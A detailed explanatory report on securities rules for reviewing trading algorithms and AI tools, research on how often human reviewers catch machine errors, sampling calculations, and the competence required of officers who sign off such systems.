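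In the United States, FINRA Rule 3120 requires one or more designated principals to test whether the firm's supervisory procedures are reasonably designed. They must report to senior management at least once a year, summarizing the results, any significant exceptions, and the changes the firm made in response. Because they test the supervision rather than the software itself, they could confirm that a principal had signed each approval for the options accounts without learning whether the software had recommended the right customers.

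Under SEC Rule 15c3-5, a broker with direct access to an exchange must review the effectiveness of its risk controls at least annually, and its chief executive must certify them each year. These controls include the limits that block an oversized order before it reaches the market.

Hong Kong's electronic trading rules, in Schedule 7 to the SFC's Code of Conduct, require a firm to test its algorithms before deployment and at least annually afterwards to make sure they operate as designed. The tests should take account of foreseeable extreme market conditions. They are good at finding software that departs from its design, but a badly designed algorithm can still pass them.

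The required interval varies by jurisdiction. In 2013, SEBI ordered Indian brokers that offered algorithmic trading to have their systems audited every six months. ASIC reports that Ontario requires firms to test automated order systems before use and annually, and that the EU and the UK require an annual test of emergency arrangements, including the kill function.

Australia already requires an annual review of automated order systems, and ASIC's draft would extend it to any system that sends orders to a market. A qualified person would assess and test the controls and read the documents describing the system. Within ten business days of the review ending, at least one officer responsible for a part of the business that used the system would state in writing whether the firm had complied with the review requirements. The firm would keep records of the review's method, scope and results for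 seven years.

The draft made an exception that let a firm skip the annual review if it had reviewed a material change during the same 12 months. This avoided duplicate work, but the annual review tested controls over the whole trading system, while the review of a change tested only the controls related to that change. A firm that replaced its method of sending orders to one exchange might therefore have gone more than a year without testing its controls for other exchanges.

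ASIC also reduced paperwork before the new rules were ready. From November 2025, firms no longer had to send it an annual notification about their automated order systems, provided that one director signed an internal statement confirming that nothing had come to the firm's attention in the previous 12 months to indicate that it could not comply. ASIC still required firms to perform the review behind the statement, which is important because a firm that had hardly looked for problems could otherwise sign it as readily as one that had looked hard.

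### Reviews that the firm schedules for itself

Some rules do not specify how often a person must carry out a review or how much it must cover. FINRA Rule 3110 permits risk-based review of transactions, and its supplementary material sets no percentage of trades, sample size or maximum gap between reviews. One firm could look closely at 1% of its trades each day and another at 5% each month, and both might comply.

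Rule 3110 sets a schedule for inspecting a firm's offices but none for inspecting its algorithms, even an algorithm that trades more than all the firm's branches combined. A firm must inspect its main supervisory offices at least once a year and most of its other branches at least every three years. This schedule dates from a time when supervisors learned about a business by visiting the people who ran it.

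In November 2025 Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, proposed guidelines on AI that would apply to securities firms as well as banks. A firm would assess each use of AI by its possible impact, its complexity and how heavily the firm relies on it, and set its controls accordingly. A program that summarises meeting notes would need much less attention than one that chooses investments for customers.

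The table sets the main requirements side by side, in order of interval.

| Rule | Who reviews | What | How often | How the rule defines depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA Rule 2360 | A qualified principal | Each customer's options account | Before the first options order | Due diligence on the customer's essential facts |
| Canadian Staff Notice 31-342 | A registered adviser | Each online client's answers and portfolio | Before the firm invests for the client | Decide whether the portfolio suits the client, and resolve conflicting answers |
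| RTS 6, Article 16 | The trader in charge and an independent risk function | All algorithmic trading | Continuously, with alerts within five seconds | Look for signs of disorderly trading |
| RTS 6, Article 11 | A person whom senior management designates | Material changes | Before each change | In proportion to the size of the change |
| RTS 6, Article 9 | Risk staff, then internal audit and senior management | Algorithms, governance and emergency plans | Every year | A list of topics, plus stress tests at twice the recent peak |
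| FINRA Rule 3120 | Designated principals | Supervisory procedures | Report at least every year | Test whether the procedures are reasonably designed |
| Hong Kong, Schedule 7 | The firm | Algorithms and the systems that run them | Before use and at least every year | Check that they operate as designed |
| ASIC's 2025 draft | A suitably qualified and experienced person | The whole trading system | Every 12 months, unless a material change prompted a review | Assess controls, read documents and run tests |
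| FINRA Rule 3110, supplementary material | A registered principal | Transactions that the firm selects by risk | No stated interval | Focus on the areas with the most violations and the greatest risk |

The fourth column gives timing in seconds, in months or by fixed events. Most entries in the last column are instructions so general that reasonable people could disagree about whether a firm had followed them.

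### What would make a review close enough?

The fullest official description of a close review comes from banking. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which both supervise US banks, published guidance on the risk of relying on a faulty model or misusing a sound one. The agencies told banks in the 2011 text to subject their models to "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who could identify a model's limits and assumptions and bring about appropriate changes. US regulators revised the guidance in 2026.

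Under the 2011 text, effective challenge depended on reviewers' incentives, competence and influence. Reviewers had stronger incentives to find faults if they had not built the model and did not earn more when it went into use. Competence included enough technical knowledge to test the model's assumptions. Influence came from formal authority, standing within the firm and the support of senior managers.

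The data scientist who built the options-approval model, a junior compliance officer and an outside expert could each fail to challenge the model effectively if working alone. The data scientist is competent to criticise it but may not want to report that six months of her own work has failed. The compliance officer has no such attachment but may not understand the statistics. The outside expert may have both the knowledge and the independence, but the executive who hired him may ignore his report because a delay would lose the firm too many new customers.

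The guidance also called for reviewers to examine whether the model's design and assumptions make sense, monitor whether it is still working as intended, and compare its predictions with what actually happened. For the options model, they would ask why it gives weight to a customer's age, then check whether the customers it classified as experienced had managed their risks. The guidance called for a periodic review of each model at least once a year, but most of it concerned how well reviewers questioned the models.

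This supervisory guidance was written for banks and does not have the force of law. A broker that belongs to a banking group may follow it as group policy. An independent broker or investment adviser has no duty to follow it, and FINRA's rules contain no equivalent definition.

Securities regulators have adopted parts of the idea. RTS 6 covers incentives and some influence by requiring an independent monitor who can hold the trader to account. ASIC's draft asked for qualified and experienced reviewers but did not require them to be independent of the system's developers. In its consultation, ASIC asked whether someone independent should validate the tests and, if so, whether that person should come from outside the firm.

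Firms find it harder to oversee software competently when they buy it from a supplier. AFMA told ASIC that commercial suppliers may refuse to release their source code, and that some products send orders through many brokers at once, so no single broker can test them properly. It suggested that the supplier should vouch for the core tests by contract and that the broker should mainly test how the product connects to the broker's systems.

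Relying on the supplier's tests would spare hundreds of brokers from repeating them, and the supplier probably knows its product best. But the supplier also has the most to gain from a favourable result. A broker that cannot see the code can still run its own cases through the product. For example, it can submit an order at ten times the market price in a test environment and see whether the product blocks it. This would not reveal how the product works, but it would give the reviewer some evidence that did not come from the supplier.

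### Fixed dates or the firm's judgement of risk?

Fixed intervals are easy to enforce. An examiner can ask for last year's annual report, and a firm that doesn't have one has broken the rule. The firm cannot argue that its algorithm was too simple to review. A fixed date also protects the reviewer from colleagues who want to postpone the work, because she can point to a deadline they cannot change.

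The weakness of an annual review is that software does not change on a yearly schedule. If a firm retrains its account-approval model at the end of every month and reviews it each January, 12 new versions will have gone into use before the next review. Monthly reviews would catch more changes, but the firm would also have to spend as much effort on an algorithm that nobody has touched for three years as on one that changes every month.

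Risk-based wording avoids this waste by letting a firm examine a new AI agent every day and an old order-routing program twice a year. AFMA argued that testing standards should vary with the type and complexity of the algorithm, and that ASIC should be wary of prescribing detailed tests while AI may still change how firms carry them out. But this approach relies on the firm's judgement, which may be poor or self-serving. The people who assess the risk often work for the business that profits from a low rating, and an examiner who disagrees must prove that the firm's choice was unreasonable. That is easiest to prove after a failure, when customers have already lost money.

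The better rules set a maximum interval between reviews and require an earlier review when something important changes. RTS 6 does this, as did ASIC's draft apart from its exception to the annual review. A maximum of one year seems defensible for a stable algorithm if someone also monitors it daily. If a model retrains itself, the firm may never receive notice of a change, so it needs a trigger based on the model's behaviour, such as a sudden rise in the share of applications the model approves.

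Neither method makes the review more thorough. Regulators may have avoided defining how thorough a review must be because the right questions differ so much between an order router and a robo-adviser, and because a detailed checklist would soon become another form to fill in. But the stress test in RTS 6 shows that a regulator can set a measurable standard for a system without prescribing its design. A regulator could also set one for the people who review a system, based on the share of faulty decisions they find, but none of the rules in the table requires a firm to measure this.

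## Do human reviewers catch a machine's errors, and how many decisions must they check?

The rules do not address a reviewer's *catch rate*, the share of faulty decisions that the reviewer recognises as faulty, but researchers have measured it. Most of the evidence comes from lending, hiring and programming, where the work resembles a principal's review of accounts or advice. The rate varies a great deal, even within one experiment. A firm needs a rough estimate of it before deciding how many files to read, because a reviewer who misses half the faults must read, on average, twice as many files to find one fault as a reviewer who misses none.

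### Bankers and recruiters with a biased adviser

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested whether professionals would correct a machine that discriminates. In the summer of 2023, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Germany and Italy for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024). Each professional picked one applicant to lend to or hire from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were drawn from 528 members of the public who, months earlier, had added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a small loan to repay. Recruiters earned more if they picked someone who had added quickly, and bankers if they picked someone who had repaid generously.

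About a third of the professionals decided without a model, and the rest saw grades from one of two models. The "fair" model ignored gender and nationality, while the "generic" model used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told people using the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Despite this warning, the professionals followed the generic model as readily as the fair one. On their own they had favoured women, but with the generic model they favoured men. Yet even when a model graded one applicant clearly above the other, they picked the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, though most of them would have earned more by following the grades. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias.

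To learn whether a reviewer can tell faulty recommendations from sound ones, a firm has to compare how often she rejects each kind. How often she disagrees with the software overall doesn't show good oversight, because a reviewer who rejects half of all recommendations at random will reject about half of the faulty ones and half of the sound ones.

Some reviewers follow the machine too closely. In a University of Washington experiment, participants chose three of five candidates to interview, with neutral or biased suggestions from a simulated AI. Their choices tended to reproduce the AI's bias, according to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*.

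In follow-up interviews, the European professionals asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation and complained that nobody told them whether their decisions had turned out well. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving reviewers data on their own performance. A principal who approves options accounts may have the same problem if she never hears which customers later lost more than they could afford.

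### People checking an AI agent

The European experiment dealt with fairness, where people can disagree about the right answer. Errors are easier to measure in programming because a program either meets its written requirements or doesn't. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic programming skills to oversee an AI agent as it wrote six short pieces of code. Two were correct. Two had a fault that made the study's automatic checks fail, with a comment explaining the problem. The other two passed the checks but had a silent defect that broke one of the requirements. The researchers had told everyone that the checks covered only basic functions.

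Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5, so an employer would have learned very little by asking reviewers whether they were sure. Time was a better clue. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not, although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

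The catch rate depended heavily on the defect, with participants fixing 75% of the defects in one task and 8% in another. It also depended on skill. Beginners fixed 17% and advanced programmers 57%, though the groups had only six and seven people. People who often used AI agents did no better than those who rarely did. If the same holds in a securities firm, a reviewer's knowledge of options will help her more than her familiarity with the approval software.

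Halfway through, the researchers showed participants how their first three programs had performed. Participants caught 28% of silent defects before this feedback and 51% afterwards. Practice may explain some of the gain, but the result supports the bankers' request to know how their decisions turned out.

Better displays have been less successful. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three studies of people checking an agent that operates a computer. Participants missed small errors with large consequences when they used a standard display, which lists the agent's steps and adds summaries. The researchers then built a display that also stated the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. It helped participants find errors faster and feel more confident, but their accuracy hardly changed. A firm that judged this display by review times and staff feedback would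 therefore have overestimated how much it improved oversight.

### Where human review has helped

Evidence from a Chinese lender, where reviewers had far more time, is more favourable to them. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied 18,490 small-business loans that 24 loan officers approved in 2024. For each application, a model recommended whether to lend, how much, at what interest rate and for how long. A loan officer then met online for about half an hour with the applicant and the colleague handling the application before making the final decision.

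The officers' decisions earned an average of 13,153 yuan per loan, and the researchers estimated that the model's terms would have earned 12,109. But the officers' changes reduced the value of about 43% of the loans. Officers added more value when they recorded facts that the model lacked, such as support from the borrower's family or the story behind a lawsuit. They added less when they came from the borrower's home town, or when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues and were under pressure to catch up.

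The study was not an experiment, and its comparison rests on some strong assumptions. The officers typically lent more money at lower rates than the model recommended, so the researchers had to assume that borrowers would have defaulted just as often on the model's terms. The pattern is still plausible, because an officer who has talked to a borrower for half an hour may have learned something that wasn't in the model's inputs. A principal who sees only the software's inputs has no such extra information to help find its errors.

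A field experiment on loan evaluation suggests that reviewers also do better when they can see why a model made its recommendation. In Arizona State University's interview *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Tian Lu, who ran the experiment, explains that only some evaluators saw the main factors behind each recommendation. They disagreed with the model about as often as the others did, but chose better when to disagree. They caught contradictions among the model's factors, and wrongly rejected fewer good borrowers without approving many more bad ones. Decisions got worse when evaluators disagreed with the model too often. Lu gives no figures for the size of these effects.

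Explanations don't help equally with every kind of error. The FCA's February 2025 research note *Credit where credit is due* tested whether consumers could spot errors in algorithm-assisted credit decisions. How much an explanation helped depended on whether the error came from incorrect data about the applicant or from a flaw in the algorithm's logic. A principal may likewise notice that a customer's income is wrong but miss that the model gives income too much weight.

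Of these studies, *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) is the closest to securities business. The experiment, run with a large European savings bank, gave customers investment advice from either AI alone or AI and a human banker together. The results ran against the common worry that bankers would spoil sound advice by overriding it needlessly. The experiment compared the two kinds of advice as a whole, so it does not show how often bankers caught bad recommendations.

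Earlier research was mixed. In a 2020 field experiment, Costello, Down and Mehta studied 428 lenders that relied on a machine's credit model and gave half of them more freedom to depart from it. On average, those lenders reduced their credit risk more than the rest did. But *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, describes an experiment in which Green and Chen (2019) asked people to make predictions about criminal defendants. An algorithm's help made participants more accurate, but they were still less accurate than the algorithm alone. In a second experiment that year, which included loan applications, Green and Chen found that participants could not reliably judge the algorithm's accuracy or their own.

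In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people and AI working together did worse than whichever was better alone. The combination tended to gain when the people alone were better than the AI, and to lose when the AI was better. A reviewer is therefore most useful on the cases she judges better than the AI does, and a firm gains little by having her review the rest.

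### Automation bias, fatigue and rare faults

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites a trial in which 40 clinicians examined knee scans for a torn ligament. Automation bias explained 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance.

People agree with a system more readily if they see its answer before forming their own, according to the survey of research in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026). A firm could hide the recommendation until the principal has read the application, but each review would take longer.

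Better software can make reviewers less careful. One participant in a preliminary study by Dissanayake and colleagues described checking an AI's work closely at first, then leaving it alone once it seemed to be doing well. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua built a mathematical model in which a person puts in less effort as the AI improves. He then hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 résumés with AI of varying quality. Recruiters with the better AI put in less effort and assessed applicants less accurately than those with the weaker AI. Putting in less effort is understandable, because if 995 of every 1,000 recommendations are sound, a reviewer who accepts them all without looking is right 99.5% of the time.

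Fatigue has a similar effect on people who want to look. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users who must repeatedly give an agent permission stop paying attention to what they are permitting. At the Chinese lender, officers added less value during peak hours and on working days around national holidays. In July 2024 the company began to judge officers partly by the quality of the loans they approved, which reduced the harm from some of their other failings. But fatigue did more damage after the change than before, so paying people to be careful does not necessarily keep them alert.

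Faults are also rare in a system that works reasonably well, which makes each one harder to notice. In the programming experiment, participants who had just seen a visible failure fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects that came next. If one correct program came in between, they fixed only 1 of 11. Only six people did those 11 tasks, so the true rate could be well above 9%. But four of each participant's six programs began with a fault, while an options principal might read 200 sound files before she reaches a bad one.

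When faulty decisions are rare, a reviewer's correct objections are harder to recognise among her false alarms. Suppose she checks 2,000 approvals, of which ten are faulty, and catches six of them. If she also wrongly questions 5% of the sound approvals, she raises about 100 false alarms. Only about one in 18 of her objections is then correct, and a manager who is used to dismissing them may dismiss the correct ones too.

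### From experiments to securities firms

None of these experiments tested principals approving options accounts or analysts closing trading alerts, so a firm can't assume its reviewers would catch errors at the same rate. Some differences should help the firm's reviewers catch more. They know the products, can telephone a customer, and may lose their jobs over a serious mistake, a risk the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment didn't face.

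Other differences suggest that a principal would catch fewer errors than the programmers did. The programmers knew that researchers were watching them, worked on only six tasks and encountered faults constantly. A principal may do the same review every day for years, with a backlog of items and a manager who wants it cleared. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that people who rely on automation for a long time lose the skills they need to judge it, an effect that an afternoon's experiment can't measure.

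A firm can reasonably assume that its reviewers miss a substantial share of faults, and that they miss some kinds far more often than others. It can measure its own catch rate with seeded errors, which are known faults placed among the cases under review.

### How many files must one officer read?

In a hypothetical example, a broker's software approves 2,000 options accounts a day, and one principal has an hour a day to review them. If she looks at them all, she has 1.8 seconds for each. If a proper reading takes three minutes, reading every file would take 100 hours a day, or 13 people working eight-hour days. She therefore has to review a sample.

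Suppose that 0.5% of the approvals are faulty, which makes ten a day, and that she recognises 60% of the faulty files she reads. The chance that a file picked at random is faulty and that she notices the fault is 0.005 × 0.6, or 0.003. She therefore has a 0.997 chance of finding nothing in one file. For *n* files, the chance of finding at least one fault is:

1 − (1 − 0.003)^n

If she checks 100 files, the chance is about 26%. For a 95% chance, she must check 998 files, which would take about 50 hours at three minutes each.

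Now suppose the firm reviews 100 files every quarter. Each review has a 26% chance of finding a faulty account, so the first detection takes nearly four reviews on average, or about a year. With 60 working days in a quarter, the software would open about 2,300 faulty accounts in that time. There is a 30% chance that all four reviews in a year find nothing.

A clean result is therefore weak evidence that the software works. Even if almost 5% of the approvals were faulty, the principal would still find no faults in 100 files about one time in 20. At that error rate, the software would be opening nearly 100 bad accounts a day. An executive who reads "100 files reviewed, no exceptions" in a quarterly report might reasonably assume the error rate is much lower.

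The table shows how the workload changes with the catch rate if 0.5% of approvals are faulty. Three of the catch rates come from the programming experiment and are there only to show a realistic range.

| Catch rate | Chance of finding a fault in 100 files | Files for a 95% chance | Hours at three minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (a perfect reviewer) | 39% | 598 | 30 |
| 75% (the most often fixed defect) | 31% | 798 | 40 |
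| 60% (the example) | 26% | 998 | 50 |
| 39% (all silent defects) | 18% | 1,535 | 77 |
| 8% (the least often fixed defect) | 4% | 7,488 | 374 |

If a fault affects one account in 200, even a perfect reviewer would probably find nothing in a quarterly sample of 100 files. Training reviewers to notice more faults helps, but the sample is too small for a fault this rare.

The principal would achieve much more in her hour a day by reading 20 files properly. Over a quarter she would read 1,200 and have a 97% chance of finding the fault, which would take her 17 working days on average. Skimming all 2,000 can still work better for faults that are visible at a glance, because she would need to notice only 0.6% of the faulty accounts to find as many as she would by reading 20 files. But a program can find faults that obvious, and it can check every application.

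### Spreading, clustering and targeting

Spreading the 100 files over the quarter, at about eight a week, does not change the 26% chance of finding the fault by the end of it. But if the fault begins just after a quarterly review, the firm would find it sooner, after an average of ten months instead of 11.6. The larger benefit may be that the reviewer stays alert, since 100 files take five hours to read in one go and eight take 24 minutes. If fatigue in the long session cut her catch rate from 60% to 40%, the quarterly review's chance of finding the fault would drop to 18%.

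Faults may also cluster in time. Suppose a corrupted data feed causes all 600 of the quarter's faulty approvals on a single day, when 30% of the new accounts are wrong. If the principal draws her 100 files at random from the whole quarter, her chance of finding a faulty approval is still 26%. She might find it easier to pull all 100 from one day, but then her chance is less than 2%, because she will almost certainly see the problem if she picks the bad day, but there are 60 days to choose from. A firm that always reviews the last day of the quarter would never see a fault that occurred only in the middle.

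It is a bigger problem if a reviewer keeps missing the same kinds of fault. The formula assumes that she has an independent 60% chance of noticing the fault in each bad file. Suppose instead that she always recognises six of ten kinds of fault and never the other four, perhaps because she doesn't understand how the model treats borrowed money. If the software is equally likely to have any one of the ten, her chance of finding its fault can't exceed 60%, however many files she reads. The gap between 75% and 8% in the programming experiment suggests that real reviewers are somewhere between these two cases. A firm with such a reviewer gains more from adding a second reviewer with different knowledge than from having her check another 500 files.

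Targeted sampling can save a lot of work if the firm knows where to look. Suppose all the faults affect customers over 70, who receive 5% of the approvals, and 6% of their accounts are faulty. The principal then needs to read only 49 of their files for a 95% chance of finding the fault, which takes about two and a half hours. But if the fault affects students instead, she could read older customers' files for years without finding it. If she takes 50 of her 100 files from older customers and 50 at random from everyone, she has a 95% chance of finding the fault she suspects and a 14% chance of finding an equally common one elsewhere.

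A firm might also use the software to flag which of its decisions need checking. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To bring both up to 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work but only 29.6% of the other's. One likely reason is that the second system gave better signals about which results were doubtful. At 2,000 decisions a day, the difference would be 192 fewer daily reviews. The saving depends on those signals, and if a system assigns high confidence to its worst decisions, they won't be sent to reviewers.

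### Which faults need automatic limits?

Sampling works for faults that are fairly common, last for weeks and do their harm slowly, such as a robo-adviser putting 5% of its customers into portfolios too risky for them. A reviewer who catches 60% of the unsuitable portfolios they check needs to review 99 files for a 95% chance of finding the problem. That takes about five hours, and most of the customers can still switch to safer portfolios. Human review also suits this fault because spotting it takes judgement. A program can check that no more than 80% of a portfolio is in shares, but a person is more likely to notice that the customer mentioned she was about to buy a house.

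Random sampling is a poor way to find rare faults, even when reviewers have plenty of time. Suppose one in 10,000 closed surveillance alerts hides real market manipulation, and an analyst would recognise 60% of such cases on a second look. The firm would have to reopen about 50,000 alerts for a 95% chance of finding at least one. At three minutes each, that would take 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one person. The firm would do better to reopen alerts on traders whose profits are unusually high or who have had several alerts closed in a month.

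The size of the review sample hardly matters for fast faults, because the damage is done before anyone draws the sample. The fault that ruined the US trading firm Knight Capital in 2012 took about 45 minutes. A firm needs automatic limits for such faults. It can cap the size of each order and the total an algorithm may have outstanding, and stop the algorithm when its losses reach a set amount. It also needs automatic limits for any single error large enough to ruin a customer or the firm, even one that happens once in a million decisions, because no realistic sample would include it beforehand.

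Limits catch only what someone thought to measure, so an algorithm can lose money steadily on thousands of small orders without breaching any limit. A firm can look for such failures by checking a sample of decisions, then turn what it finds into a new limit. For example, if the principal discovers that the software has been approving students who claim long trading experience, the firm can block those applications automatically from the next day, and she can focus on faults that a program cannot yet detect.

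## What must the named officer know about the system?

A principal who doesn't understand how an account-approval model treats borrowed money will keep missing the same faults, however many files she reads. Few securities rules require her to understand it. Most competence rules concern an officer's knowledge of the products and the law. The rules that mention software usually apply to someone else, such as the compliance staff, the developer or a colleague the firm doesn't have to name.

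### A general understanding for compliance staff

One of the most explicit rules is Article 2 of the UK text of RTS 6, in the chapter *General organisational requirements*. It requires a firm to ensure that its compliance staff have "at least a general understanding" of how its trading systems and algorithms operate. Compliance staff must be in continuous contact with colleagues who have detailed technical knowledge. They must also be able to use the kill function themselves or have contact at all times with the people who can. Better Regulation's *Role of the compliance function* shows the same wording in the EU version.

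Suppose an algorithm normally offers to buy and sell a drug company's shares at steady prices, but starts buying heavily after a news report. The compliance officer should know that this algorithm isn't supposed to react to news, which developer to call, and who can stop it. She doesn't need to be able to find the faulty line of code.

Article 2 does not specify how detailed a "general understanding" must be. Article 3 requires compliance and risk staff to have enough knowledge to follow up automatic alerts and enough authority to challenge the traders. It also requires the firm to employ enough people with technical knowledge of its systems and to keep their skills up to date through training. Neither article specifies what the senior managers who approve the firm's annual validation report must know.

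### What the FCA found at ten trading firms

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined how ten principal trading firms, which trade with their own money, had applied RTS 6. The FCA read each firm's latest self-assessment and validation report, asked for data, and met the firms to discuss particular areas.

Compliance staff at some firms had very strong technical knowledge, and before an algorithm went into use they asked its developers how it would behave in the market. At other firms they knew too little to challenge the traders effectively. Some poorly understood even the controls that block or flag bad trades, because they had taken little part in overseeing them. An officer who doesn't know that a cap on order size applies to each order separately could easily believe that it limits the algorithm's total position.

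Firms that used third-party algorithms relied on the supplier's simulation tests, and some did not have a good technical understanding of how the supplier had developed the algorithms. Some self-assessments also did not cover compliance training.

The FCA does not say how many of the ten firms had each weakness, and ten firms are too few to show how common the weaknesses are. But algorithmic trading is central to these firms' business, and RTS 6 had applied to them since 2018. Compliance staff at a broker that runs a few algorithms alongside its main business may well know less.

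The review also found that many firms kept a detailed inventory of their algorithms, which could help an officer who cannot read code. The inventory recorded what each algorithm was meant to do, who owned it, who could operate it and where it traded. Some entries included risk limits. If an algorithm's entry gives a limit of £2 million of shares and the officer sees it holding £3 million, something is clearly wrong, even if the officer doesn't know the cause.

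Some firms required a senior manager to approve every change to an algorithm, however small. This requirement ensures that the manager hears about each change, but the manager still needs a way to judge it.

### Australia's split between the adviser and the algorithm

Australian guidance on robo-advice has the clearest division between the officer's qualifications and knowledge of the software. People who give personal investment advice to retail clients in Australia generally need a degree, and they must pass an exam, keep up their training and follow a code of ethics. New entrants also complete a year of supervised work. These standards would apply to nobody when software generates the advice, because no individual is directly involved in giving it.

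ASIC's *Providing digital financial product advice to retail clients* (RG 255, 2016) requires "at least one responsible manager who meets the training and competence standards". The requirement mainly affects managers who had qualified through years of experience instead of formal training. ASIC expected only a few existing firms to lack a suitable manager.

Under the guide, a firm should also have at least one person with a general understanding of the technology and algorithms, and at least one who can thoroughly review the advice the algorithms produce. ASIC expects the firm to have people who "understand the rationale, risks and rules behind the algorithms underpinning the digital advice", but does not expect every firm to understand the code.

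A note adds that the person who understands the technology and the person who reviews the advice "do not need to be the same people". The guide does not require the responsible manager to be either of them. A firm could therefore appoint a well-qualified financial adviser as its responsible manager, employ an engineer who knows the algorithm, and have a junior adviser check the results. The manager would recognise good advice for a 60-year-old with a mortgage, but would not know that the software ignores mortgages.

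ASIC says it "requires" a firm to have a qualified manager, but says only that the firm "should" have someone who understands the algorithm. According to ASIC's guide, "should" marks how a firm would generally comply with the law. A firm may propose another way to comply, but ignoring such an expectation makes further inquiry by ASIC more likely.

These expectations also apply to firms that buy their software. In the guide's example, a licensed firm pays an unlicensed company to build its whole advice platform. The firm remains responsible for the advice and for monitoring the algorithm, and ASIC expects it to understand the algorithm's rationale, risks and rules. When a business applies for a licence, ASIC may ask who will have that knowledge.

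Some critics thought the minimum was too low. In Money Management's *ASIC robo guidance not adequate*, Paul Resnik pointed out that a robo-advice firm needed someone who understood the algorithm and someone who could review the advice, but that one employee could fill both roles. Resnik's company, FinaMetrica, sold tools for assessing clients' risk tolerance, so it stood to gain from stricter standards. He still read the guide correctly, although ASIC says that larger and more complex businesses need more people.

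ASIC updated the guide in June 2021 to reflect earlier changes to advisers' training standards, and in March 2022 to reflect breach reporting reforms that began in October 2021. Neither update concerned knowledge of algorithms. ASIC's *Regulatory tracker 2026* (2026) lists no change to the guide between January and 2 December 2026, so the expectations for robo-advisers date from before firms had today's language models.

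### Registration and examinations in the United States

FINRA requires people who know the software to learn the law. Its rule, announced in Regulatory Notice 16-21, *SEC Approves Rule to Require Registration of Associated Persons*, took effect on 30 January 2017. It covers anyone primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying an algorithmic trading strategy and, according to the National Law Review, anyone who supervises or directs that work from day to day. They must pass the Series 57 examination and register as securities traders.

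Before the change, a trader who helped create a strategy had to register, but the developer working beside him might not. FINRA wanted developers to know the rules their software could break. The SEC's approval order mentions failure to check the accuracy of orders as one problem that had arisen from algorithmic trading. The examination covers basic regulatory obligations, not programming skill.

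Mondaq's *FINRA to expand registration requirements for developers of algorithmic trading strategies* reports that FINRA wanted each firm to register at least one person who understood, and was responsible for, both a strategy's design and its technological implementation. This rule comes closer than any other in this section to joining responsibility with technical knowledge. However, the people registered are responsible for the strategy's design, while a principal remains responsible for supervising the trading.

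The rule covers only systems that can generate orders automatically. It excludes software that suggests a trade for a person to enter and software that approves options accounts. The data scientist who built the broker's account-approval model therefore does not have to register as a developer, even though the model affects 2,000 customers a day.

Principals must pass examinations on supervision. FINRA's separate category for principals who supervise securities trading took effect in January 2016. To qualify, a candidate must pass both the traders' examination and the Series 24. The five parts of the Series 24 cover the firm's registration and staff, its general business, its customers, its trading, and its investment banking and research. A candidate needs to know the rules on risk controls, but none of the parts covers how software works. The examinations for options principals likewise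 cover products and rules but not the firm's approval model.

### Other standards for the person who signs off

Britain leaves part of this assessment to firms. Under its certification regime, a firm must certify at least once a year that employees in certain jobs are fit to do them. These include employees who approve the use of a trading algorithm or changes to it, or who monitor whether it still complies with the firm's obligations. The firm must consider each employee's qualifications, training and competence, but the FCA does not examine or approve each person. The certificate's reliability therefore depends on how well the firm can assess an employee who may know more about algorithms than his assessors do.

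Hong Kong's responsible officers need relevant qualifications, industry and management experience, and knowledge of local rules. The SFC's electronic trading rules separately require a firm to ensure that people who design or use its trading algorithms are suitably qualified. As in Australia, the officer who is accountable for the business and the person who understands the algorithm can be different people.

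IOSCO came closer to combining the two in its 2021 report on AI and machine learning at market intermediaries and asset managers. It recommended that senior managers designate a suitably senior person or group, with relevant skills and knowledge, to sign off the first use of a system and any substantial update. ASIC's 2025 consultation paper notes that IOSCO also recommended that regulators require firms to have enough skill and experience to oversee the AI they use. ASIC extends this point to trading algorithms and data from outside suppliers. IOSCO's recommendations do not bind firms, and they allow a group to qualify even if no single member has all the relevant knowledge.

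The EU AI Act has the most complete description of what an overseer needs. Under Article 26, a firm using a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. But Article 26, like Article 14, has a postponed start and a narrow scope that excludes most trading and advice systems.

| Rule | Whom it covers | What the person must know or show |
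|---|---|---|
| RTS 6, Article 2 | Compliance staff | A general understanding of the firm's algorithms |
| RG 255, training standard | At least one responsible manager | The qualifications of a financial adviser |
| RG 255, human resources | At least one person in the business | The algorithm's rationale, risks and rules |
| FINRA Regulatory Notice 16-21 | People primarily responsible for trading algorithms, and their day-to-day supervisors | Securities rules, by examination |
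| FINRA's Series 24 | Principals | Supervision and securities rules, by examination |
| UK certification regime | People who approve or monitor trading algorithms | Fitness and competence, in the firm's judgement |
| IOSCO's 2021 measures | A designated senior person or group | Relevant skills and knowledge to sign off a system |
| AI Act, Article 26 | People who oversee high-risk systems | Necessary competence, training and authority |

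The examinations are the easiest of these requirements to verify, but they test knowledge of the law. The requirements about a particular system are much vaguer, and none has an official test.

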